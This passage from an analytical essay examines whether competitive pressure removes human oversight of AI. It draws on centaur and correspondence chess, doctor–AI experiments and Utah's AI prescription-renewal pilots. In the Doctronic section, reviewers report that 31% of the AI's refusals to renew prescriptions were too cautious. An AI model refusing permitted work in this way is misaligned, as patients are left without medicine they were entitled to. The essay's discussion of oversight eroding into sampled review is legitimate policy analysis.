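Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the claim that dropping control is profitable. They predict that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". If so, a firm does better by keeping control whatever its rivals do, and neither game applies. They acknowledge that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and cite American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants. Those races happened because companies could pass the cost of poor safety on to others, and they ended when regulation made the companies bear it. On this view, the fourth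 and fifth premises describe an industry that has not yet been regulated.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads on safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its notoriously lax self-driving unit. They believe safety helped cause these outcomes. But the sample is only four companies, including Tesla, on which they reserve judgment, and the loss of a licence is evidence for the power of regulators at least as much as for that of markets. A bigger difficulty for the centaur proposal is that Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so competition rewarded safety and removed the human driver at the same time. That doesn't trouble Narayanan and Kapoor, who want people to control AI systems but don't insist that a person take part in each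 decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample to their own case. TikTok pushed its competitors towards feeds that rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. Investigators can usually trace the harm in a car crash to the product, but researchers still dispute what the feeds have done to people. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis. Their argument is therefore strongest for civilian products whose failures are visible and easy to trace.

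On the third premise, they argue that superhuman speed matters in few real-world tasks. They treat chess as an exception, and say that engineers can automate the fast parts of running a nuclear reactor while people control the whole. They seem right about what tasks require, but competition can make speed matter even when the task itself doesn't require it, as in freight bidding.

The two sides also draw opposite lessons from an AI's good record. Narayanan and Kapoor find it reassuring that organisations let a system make consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable in lesser ones. In Hendrycks's scenario, people stop checking a system because its record is good. A record can be good evidence of ordinary reliability, but it is much weaker evidence about rare harms. If one proposal in 10,000 is unacceptable, a system that makes 1,000 proposals a year has about a 90% chance of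 making no unacceptable ones that year, and its owner could easily conclude that the reviewer was a waste of money.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position for a period of faster progress. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. By the same reasoning, hospital rules and professional norms could keep a human in place long after a machine can do the job better. They also see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to verify, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended work. Expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced in their first tests. If the gap lasts, rivals will find it harder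 to drop the human from open-ended work, which supports an objection to the second premise.

Slow institutions do not reliably keep a human in the loop, however. A legislature that takes years to permit an unsupervised system may also take years to restrict one, and a startup can deploy it in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues also do not want to preserve every human role. They regard resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an obstacle to progress, and they want institutions to reform. Their essay announces a research organisation, STABL, and sets out its worldview, so they state the claim about pace more than they test it.

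### The human who stays and takes orders

Competition may also keep humans on the team but put the machine in charge. In *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke argue that AI has become better at the mental work of war than robots are at the physical work. Software can combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to identify targets almost in real time. Robots still struggle with mud, snow and forests, and people will have to load weapons and service engines for some time. The cheapest team in many settings would therefore be one in which a machine directs humans who do the physical work. They call this team a minotaur, after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body.

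They find minotaurs already at work in civilian life. Software in Amazon's warehouses decides where to store goods so that they will be quickest to collect, and workers need its directions to find them. Long-haul truckers increasingly follow routes that an algorithm assigns, while sensors report their speed and driving, and some systems penalise them automatically. In the freight example, the driver would remain after the dispatcher was gone. The driver could still veto a decision, in a sense, by refusing to drive through the night, but would have less power than anyone else in the company.

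Sparrow and Henschke also think that commanders will often have an ethical reason to hand authority to machines. As the pace of battle increases, an AI that directs troops may prevent friendly fire and keep more of them alive. A commander could therefore drop the human veto out of concern for soldiers' lives, even though the veto might have protected people on the other side.

Their forecast depends on robots continuing to lag behind software. If robots catch up, physical work becomes as easy to automate as mental work. Until then, an army could keep all its soldiers while software makes every important decision.

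### What would count as evidence

The most informative tests of the argument come from fields where the AI does at least as well alone as with a human. If a human with real influence remains in such a field for years, at least one of the premises must have failed, and the details of the case should show which. A human who remains during a cyborg period, when the human still improves the AI's results, is not evidence against the argument. Cases where humans are removed also need careful interpretation, since a firm may drop people simply because the machine is better and nobody is harmed, and then no safeguard has been lost.

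| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The human costs time or money | The system runs faster or more cheaply once approval ends | Approval fits into time when the system would be waiting anyway |
| Rivals can drop the human | Systems without a human match or beat hybrids in real use | Systems stall or fail without people, especially on open-ended work |
| The gain decides contests | Operators that drop the human take business or win battles from similar ones that don't | Hybrids hold their position for years against rivals without humans |
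| The harm falls mostly on others | Operators cause serious harm and keep their customers, licences and profits | Accidents cost operators more than they saved by dropping the human |
| Nothing binds all rivals | Rivals evade the rule, get it repealed or move beyond its reach | A rule covers every serious rival and survives a time when breaking it would have paid |

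## Chess, 1998 to 2026: how the human partner stopped mattering

Chess is a good first test of the argument because it has a long record of people and machines playing as partners, and every game ends with a clear result. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a six-game match. Kasparov responded by asking what would happen if people played alongside computers instead of against them. In an essay for the *New York Review of Books*, he describes the aim as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine" (Kasparov 2010).

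### From León to freestyle

Kasparov tried the idea in León, Spain, in June 1998, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running a chess *engine*, a program that searches possible continuations and scores the resulting positions. The six-game match ended 3–3. Shortly before, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, so the computers seem to have cancelled much of his advantage, though six games are too few to establish that.

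León hosted more of these events until 2002. Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online tournaments, known as the PAL/CSS events, under *freestyle* rules, which let entrants use any engines, databases or teammates. Two American amateurs who called themselves ZackS won the first tournament, running several engines on three computers. Many people had expected grandmasters with good computers to win it.

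Kasparov concluded that a good process mattered more than the strength of either partner. Weak players with machines and a good process could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player who used a machine less well. This became the most famous lesson of centaur chess, and an encouraging one, because people can learn a process.

One tournament was weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. An entry built on Hydra, a chess supercomputer from the United Arab Emirates, won the second event, and Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the leading engine Rybka, won two of the others. Access to a strong machine clearly mattered a lot. A programmer can also eventually turn a good process into code.

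### What the human did

Before a game, a freestyle player searched databases of past games for openings that would suit the team or trouble the opponent. During the game, the player directed the engine's search. Engines of that era divided their time among many continuations and could miss a good plan that took a long time to work. A player who suspected that such a plan existed could enter its first few moves and have the engine analyse the resulting position.

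The player also chose between engines that recommended different moves. According to *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, a blog the economist Tyler Cowen co-writes, this was usually the human's main contribution, more than their own chess judgment. That would explain how amateurs could win, since choosing between engines doesn't require finding the best move oneself. It does require knowing which engine to trust in which kind of position, and the manager of the twenty freight loads lacked that sort of knowledge.

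### Whether the teams outplayed the engines

The most thorough comparison is *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. It compares 850 freestyle performances from the PAL/CSS events with 849 performances by computers playing alone in the same years. Each performance is one entrant's play in an event, or in ten games of a longer match, and includes at least 100 moves.

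Regan analysed the games with Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013, and measured the quality of play in three ways. The first was the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's choice. The second was the average error, meaning how much worse Stockfish rated the moves played than its own choice. The third was the same error scaled to the state of the game, because players make larger errors when one side is already ahead. Regan left out positions in which either side led by more than the equivalent of three pawns.

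The two groups were almost the same size, so equally good play would have given each about half of the top places. On agreement with Stockfish, the freestyle group took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two error measures, it took slightly less than half of the top places.

These results are compatible, because a player can agree with Stockfish more often and still have a larger average error. Suppose a team matches Stockfish on 70 moves out of 100 and loses a tenth of a pawn on each of the others, for an average error of 0.03 pawns. An engine that matches on only 60 moves but loses a twentieth of a pawn on each of the others has an average error of 0.02. So the 42 places out of 50 don't show that the teams played better chess. They may partly reflect that teams with several engines tended to settle on moves most strong engines would choose, and Stockfish 4 was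 another strong engine.

However, the error measures may be unfair to the teams. The computers' good results on those measures came from long matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines. Those engines had two hours for their first 40 moves and another hour for the next 20, while the freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move.

The engine Regan used to judge these games also rarely took more than 20 seconds over a move, much less than the players had. He compares this to measuring the particles in a pond with a net. Most slip through, but a dirtier pond still leaves more in the net. He had first run the study with Rybka 3, but redid it because many of the teams had used versions of Rybka themselves, which could have made their moves look better than they were.

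A harder problem is that the study doesn't isolate the human's contribution. It compares moves from separate events rather than the results of games between teams and engines, and the human in a freestyle entry could be anyone from a heavily involved grandmaster to an operator who did almost nothing. Regan's numbers are consistent with a small human contribution in 2005–2008, but also with none, if the teams' advantage came from running several engines at once.

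In later freestyle events, centaur teams competed against engines playing alone. In the 2017 Ultimate Challenge, an engine called Zor finished first and the best centaur came third. This is only one tournament, but by then a human partner no longer gave a team an obvious advantage.

### The optimists and their critics

Cowen did much to spread the hopeful view of centaur chess. His book *Average Is Over* (2013) used freestyle teams as a model for future work, in which people who worked well with machines would do well. By the time it was published, he could already see that the teams' advantage over engines was shrinking.

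In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess and, within 24 hours of playing against itself, could beat Stockfish convincingly. Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over Skynet Goes Live* (2017) concluded that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to a chess team.

DeepMind's result didn't quite support the blog's verdict. AlphaZero had beaten another engine, not a person working with an engine, and nobody had tested whether a person could improve AlphaZero's play. In 2017, Kasparov was still confident that a team with the right operator could beat the best computer. But a much stronger engine leaves a human partner fewer mistakes to correct, so the verdict looks more premature than wrong.

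The 2024 post on Marginal Revolution describes how software then took over the arbitrator's job. AlphaZero and Stockfish work on quite different principles, so it was again worth asking which engine to trust in a given position. Tom Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind built a program that combined up to ten AI systems, each trained to play in a different style, and switched to another when one approach got stuck. It played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles designed to baffle engines. ZackS had been right that several advisers could beat one, but choosing between them no longer required a person.

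The writer Gwern Branwen had been harsher about the optimists, in a comment that avturchin (2018) reposted as *Gwern about centaurs*. Gwern called it "very irresponsible" to offer centaur chess as a reason not to worry about unemployment, because engines were bound to keep improving until the human became a liability. Gwern estimated that the centaur era in chess "lasted barely a decade", and would have been shorter if serious research had continued after Deep Blue. For Go, Gwern's estimate was "a year at best". The repost's headline extends the argument to every useful human–machine combination, with a limit of ten years, but two board games are not enough evidence for such a general claim.

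A reader objected that players in chess and Go have limited options and complete information, so the games are a poor guide to other human work. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had been happy to generalise from chess while they liked the answer. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection, which, if correct, also counts against pessimists who generalise from chess.

### Ideas beyond the engine's horizon

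Correspondence chess, once played by post and now on a server, is a better place to look for a lasting human contribution because players have days to think about a move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, so practically every serious competitor is a centaur.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, an American who won the federation's 32nd world championship, gives examples of what a person could still add. One is his game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, which followed a published opening book for twenty moves. The book and the engines then favoured castling, which led to an endgame with an extra pawn for White. The engines rated this endgame highly because of the pawn, but it would have been a draw. Each side would have had one bishop, moving on squares of opposite colours, and Black could set up a blockade that White's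 bishop could never attack. Edwards saw this and instead offered an exchange of rooks, which led to an endgame he could win. The win took 56 more moves and was too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

In a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, Edwards played a bishop move on move 12 that both people and machines had overlooked. In a shallow search, the move seemed to lose a piece. White's winning position became clear only a few moves further on. Edwards calls the idea "human inspired and computer confirmed". A month after the game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

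These games are good evidence that a person could improve an engine's play as late as 2017, nineteen years after León. Gwern's "barely a decade" is therefore too short for correspondence chess, where players have more time to think, even if it fits the faster games.

Both wins were also chosen for publication by the winner, and nobody knows how often a human idea made things worse. They also don't show that finding those moves required a person. Once Edwards had the engine analyze the bishop move, its evaluation supported his choice, so a longer search on more powerful hardware might have found the move without him. The cyborg period is over if a project would gain more from spending its next dollar on hardware than on human effort, even though the human still has good ideas.

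Edwards thinks neural-network engines, which learn to evaluate positions from examples, changed everything within about two years. When he checked his old games with them, he found serious errors in almost every game. The only hope he still sees is to manoeuvre for a very long time in positions where the pawns are locked together, which he tried in the world championship final against Sergey Osipov.

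The plan was to tempt one of Black's pawns forward, step by step, until White could break through elsewhere. The first step was easy, but the next took 37 moves. Edwards believed he could force the one after that, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is enough for a draw under the rules of chess. He tried another route, but the players agreed a draw after 119 moves. Edwards believes that his plan was still beyond the engines of the time.

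### A championship without wins

Hans Berliner won the fifth correspondence championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. Wins have since become rare even for the champion, as the ICCF's crosstables for later finals show, including *World Championship 18 Final*, *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*.

| Final | Years | Champion's result |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 12 more wins than losses |
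| 18th | 2003–2005 | 8 wins in 14 games |
| 24th | 2009–2011 | 6 wins in 16 games |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 3 wins in 16 games |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 2 more wins than losses |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 1 win in 16 games for each of ten joint champions |

Edwards was the champion with two more wins than losses, and he says that one of his wins came from a clerical error.

In the next final, every win resulted from the death of Aleksandr Dronov, the winner of the 29th final, on 7 December 2023. By late November the players had finished 55 games and drawn them all, as Uski (2023) reported in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, joking that 17 copies of Stockfish were playing each other. Another member predicted that the only win might come from somebody copying an engine's move wrongly, and a third thought that a player might withdraw.

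Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, gives the final count as 126 draws and 10 wins, all ten resulting from Dronov's death. The sixteen surviving players drew all 120 games among themselves. The ten who received wins against Dronov shared the title, and the six who had drawn with him finished half a point behind. Two of the joint champions drew their game with each other in 15 moves.

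The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players instead of the usual 17, because the federation couldn't find enough who were qualified and willing. Twenty months later, Tani (2026) reported that 54% of the games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!"

All these draws probably mean that hardly any of the finalists improve their engines enough to matter. If one player's judgment regularly added something that another's did not, it should sometimes win a game. The finalists would also draw with each other if they all improved their engines equally, but that would be a strange coincidence among people with different experience, working habits and ideas about chess. In the break-even formula, a player who copies the engine's moves corrects no mistakes and adds only an occasional slip.

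The results do support the view that a hybrid need not be worse than its AI. A player who always defers to a good engine plays almost as well as the engine alone, and in these finals deferring was enough to draw against any opponent.

The organisers have been looking for ways to make the contest decisive again. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) puts the share of draws at around 98% in many tournaments and describes a trial of Venceslav Rutar's scoring system. A win earns five points and a loss none. In a draw, the player who finishes with more material gets three points and the opponent gets one, or each gets two if they have equal material. The trial began on 15 November 2025 with 13 strong players and 78 games, and Nickel expected to wait months for the first results.

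One reader objected that the player with more material is not always closer to winning, and that players would become more cautious. Another asked why the federation doesn't ban engines, but noted that only statistical analysis could reveal who was using one at home. Without a way to check, a ban wouldn't stop the players who most wanted to win.

Another ICCF event makes players start from unbalanced openings chosen by the organisers, as engine tournaments do. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum thread started by Uski (2025), one participant was pleased to be in a tournament where "99% of the games will not be draws". Either change could produce a winner, but neither would by itself restore the human's contribution. A player with more computing power might collect most of the three-point draws, or most games might go to whoever gets the better side of the opening.

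People still enter ICCF tournaments and still approve every move. Tani's two reports show that the championship's preliminary round grew from 180 players in 2025 to 221 in 2026, although entries to another class of ICCF tournaments fell by 8%.

The removal argument predicts a different outcome. In correspondence chess, a player gains nothing by dropping the human. The rules already allow time for the person's approval, and the title is for people, so an engine can't enter without one. The first, third and fifth premises fail, and the human has stayed. The human's influence still disappeared, because the engines improved until a player could do no better than follow them. A rule can therefore keep people in the loop and still leave them with nothing to contribute.

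### How far the analogy reaches

Chess may exaggerate how completely the human's contribution can vanish. A chess game seems to end in a draw when both sides play well, so once engines could reliably hold a draw, even a brilliant human partner could add little. Most work has no such limit, since a slightly better drug or freight schedule is still worth something, however good the last one was. But Go hardly ever ends in a draw, and if Gwern's estimate is right, its centaur era was far shorter than that of chess, so draws can't be the whole explanation.

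Amodei drew on the history of chess when he predicted a short centaur phase in software engineering. Gwern's point about research supports that prediction. Centaur chess lasted partly because few people were working seriously on better engines, whereas AI companies are spending enormous sums on better programming models.

AlphaZero could improve by playing itself because the rules of chess determine who has won. In programming, tests can show whether code works, but a person has to judge whether the program is what the customer wanted. This difference makes the length of the chess era a weak guide to how long the human partner will matter in other fields. Even within chess, the era lasted from ten to more than twenty years on the broad definition, depending on how long the players had to think.

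The chess analogy is weakest as a guide to how well a human works as a safeguard. Chess has a fixed goal that both players accept, and no legal move violates human values, so the human partner can contribute only skill. In correspondence chess the human has a very strong veto, because the server waits for days until the player approves a move. But the only reason to refuse the engine's move is to play a better one. Refusing a move because it is ugly may lose half a point without protecting anyone.

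A freight dispatcher might know less than the AI about routes and prices and still be right to keep a tired driver off the road. But the company pays the dispatcher to catch bad bids, and chess shows how the dispatcher could lose that part of the job. Chess players never had to face the question of whether anyone would then pay a dispatcher just to keep tired drivers off the road.

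## Medical diagnosis: what a doctor adds to an AI's answer

A doctor who works with an AI has to get the diagnosis right and also make sure that the patient wants the treatment, since patients can have good reasons to refuse the best one. The second job doesn't arise in chess, where a player never has a good reason to refuse the best move. The best-known experiments on doctors and AI all concern the first job.

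### The average across 106 experiments

The review that Wilson and colleagues cite, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers medicine and many other fields. It draws 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did worse than the better of the two partners alone, with a Hedges' *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the loss would be 2.3 points.

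The average combines a gain where people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46) with a loss where the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People correctly spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own score. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

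The human–AI combinations did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), so an AI usually helps a doctor more than the doctor helps the AI. But the papers appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most of the systems they tested were far weaker than current models. If the pattern holds, adding a person will lower the score on more tasks as AI improves. In nearly all the experiments, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance.

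*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that these results are too pessimistic. The typical experiment gave people about 30 cases and no practice, and never told them which answers had been right. Ten of the 74 papers included such feedback. Human–AI combinations did slightly better than the stronger partner alone with feedback (*g* = 0.12) and worse without it (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the papers varied feedback deliberately, so some other feature of the studies may explain the difference.

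Doctors don't always get good feedback either. A radiologist who dismisses a shadow on a scan may never hear what it turned out to be. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, people who had useful signals learned to go along with the better-performing AI. Doing so raises the score, but correspondence chess players learned to do the same.

### How doctors use the advice

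*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) reports the most informative radiology experiment. Radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities on chest X-rays, with or without an AI's prediction and with or without the patient's clinical history. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reanalyses the data, reports that in one part of the experiment 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each of the four combinations.

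The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image.

To see why the second mistake matters, suppose 10% of similar patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without, so the odds rise to 6 to 9, or 40%. The AI also reports 40%, based on the same shadow, so the right answer is still 40%. A radiologist who counts the AI's report as new evidence multiplies the odds by six again and gets 36 to 9, or 80%.

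Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The radiologists did contribute by using the clinical history, which improved their readings, while the AI in the experiment saw only the image. This contribution may not last, because a hospital can also give the history to a newer AI.

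Radiologists may follow bad advice even if they give too little weight to good advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
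|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

The last column applies the break-even formula to these results. Each group would improve on an AI only if the AI's accuracy were below the figure shown. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced readers corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. That group had only five readers, however, and putting a mammogram in the wrong category does not always mean missing a cancer.

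Language models have produced a similar result outside radiology. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, a leading model at the time. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

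The physicians had access to the better answer but mostly failed to benefit from it. However, the researchers had worked on the prompt they gave GPT-4, while the physicians had no training in using the model. The written cases also favoured the model, because somebody had already questioned and examined the patient and decided which findings to write down, which a doctor normally has to do first.

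### In everyday use

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

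The falling rejection rate could mean that the radiologists had learned how reliable the software was, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but most reading errors aren't fatal and so wouldn't affect it. The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, although the total number of scans rose by only 16%. Fewer radiologists seem to have been doing more of the reading, so pressure to remove the human can reduce the number of people involved even where a person still reviews each scan.

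Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's would help to distinguish between learning and inattention. The seven clinical studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) all did this. Researchers can then count how often doctors abandoned a wrong diagnosis after seeing the AI's, and how often they abandoned a right one.

Doctors may also lose skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they introduced it to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. But the doctors were experienced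 and the two periods were only months apart, which makes Passi's worry about eroding oversight skills more concrete. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI will probably also notice fewer of those that the AI misses.

### Where the doctor has already gone

In a few narrow tasks, the AI now works without a doctor. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for eye damage caused by diabetes and gives a result that no clinician has to interpret. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist. In Europe, Oxipit's ChestLink received approval in 2022 to report on chest X-rays that it considers normal, leaving the rest to radiologists. Both systems divide the cases between AI and doctor, as Agarwal and colleagues advise, instead of having the two share each case.

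Utah has gone further. Since January 2026, it has let Doctronic, an AI service, renew residents' prescriptions for about 190 medicines. The patient pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

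At least three other companies have similar permission. Nolla Health's AI can issue *first* prescriptions for acne creams, and August AI, a health app, will authorise routine refills but had not started by early October (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Legion Health plans to renew psychiatric medicines for stable patients by the end of 2026 (Constantin, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, 2026).

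| Company | What the AI may do | When a clinician must approve first | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 medicines | First 250 patients | All of the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Nolla Health | Start or renew acne creams | First 100 patients | Daily for the next 500 patients, then a weekly sample |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric medicines | First 250 requests | Unclear or riskier requests still go to a clinician |

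Each programme in the table keeps a human in the loop only during a test stage. Once the quota is met, doctors see routine prescriptions only after they have gone out, if at all.

Doctronic's early results give some idea of what would change. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and one or the other approved 97% of the recommendations. If the other 3% remained doubtful, 1,000 recommended renewals would include 30 doubtful ones. Reviewing a 10% sample would find about three of them, after the pharmacy already had the prescription.

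These doubtful renewals may do little harm. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that Utah officials prepared for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, so some of the objections reflect ordinary differences between doctors. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and the numbers are small. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites the Utah radio station KUER.

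The reviewers also thought that 31% of the AI's refusals were too cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. In a commentary that TechTarget describes, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warns that once an AI system is in use, its maker may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it received at first.

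In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards and calling on the state to suspend the programme. Officials declined. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that the list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical situation has changed (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The state has since taken a drug for irregular heartbeats off the list.

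Doctronic's best reply is that the human veto often existed only in name. In its proposal to the state, the company points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. So an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be more careful than the doctor it replaces. Doctronic adds that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, so some patients would otherwise go without the medicine.

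### Who is liable and who pays

Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible if it harms the patient. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether an AI company takes on the same responsibility, because courts have not yet had to decide. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI. Its contract leaves patients free to sue and requires the company to cover claims against the state agencies involved.

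Under the contract, a doctor also can't be disciplined if their only part in a renewal is to be "the named prescriber" and they never deal with the patient. This doctor is almost the opposite of a liability sponge. Their name is on the prescription, but they didn't make the decision, and the licensing authority doesn't treat them as responsible for it.

Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts think it is a medical device that needs permission from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company's executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had asked for that permission. The FDA says it has not authorised any AI chatbots.

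If courts make the company pay for harm, it has a reason to keep doctors wherever they prevent enough harm. But the low prices of these services leave little money to pay doctors. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a physician and $4 for an AI prescription renewal, and even a few minutes of a physician's time probably costs more than $4. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. IDx-DR has a more conventional arrangement. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays for the test, and the manufacturer has said it accepts liability for the AI's performance.

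According to the fifth premise of the removal argument, a human stays only if the rules bind every competitor. State medical laws used to do that, but Utah now waives them for companies that apply, and Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes. A company can therefore choose one of these states without having to persuade all fifty. Doctronic, for example, told Fierce Healthcare that it chose Utah partly because its programme was the most mature.

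### What an accurate answer leaves out

Suppose an AI correctly finds early prostate cancer in a 78-year-old man and recommends surgery. The operation is a sound treatment, but it carries a risk of incontinence, and he would rather have regular check-ups and keep travelling with his wife. A good doctor would ask what he wants before booking the operation. Asking would not improve a diagnostic accuracy score, because the diagnosis was already correct.

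In medicine the value veto belongs mainly to the patient. The doctor helps the patient use it by explaining the choice, asking about the patient's aims, and noticing when the patient has agreed out of fear or confusion. A doctor can also refuse to provide a treatment the patient wants if it would do more harm than good.

Utah still requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with an AI, obtain their consent, and let them ask for a physician at any point. But agreeing to use an AI is different from deciding whether to stay on a medicine. The questions in Doctronic's proposal cover whether the drug works and is safe, but not whether the patient still wants it. Asking for a renewal usually implies that they do, though some people keep taking a drug because nobody has told them they could stop.

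None of the experiments described here measures how well a doctor protects a patient's aims. The radiology and mammography studies scored readings of images, and Goh and colleagues graded diagnostic reasoning. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that people may need to stay involved where an AI "does not align with human values", but the results they combined are scores such as accuracy and error. Doctronic's contract requires figures on patient satisfaction, speed, and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician. The requests for a physician come closest to measuring this protection, but they leave out patients who didn't realise they had something to discuss.

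A direct test would count how often a doctor, an AI, and the two together notice that the standard treatment conflicts with something the patient cares about. The doctor might not notice more of these conflicts than the AI, because an AI can spend an hour asking a patient what matters to them, while many doctors have only ten minutes.

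## Coding agents: how programmers stopped approving each step

In Utah's prescription pilots, doctors approve everything at first and later review only a sample. Programmers made a similar change in 2025 and 2026 when they stopped approving each step a coding agent took, but no regulator decided when they could do so. Amodei expected programmers' centaur phase to be very brief.

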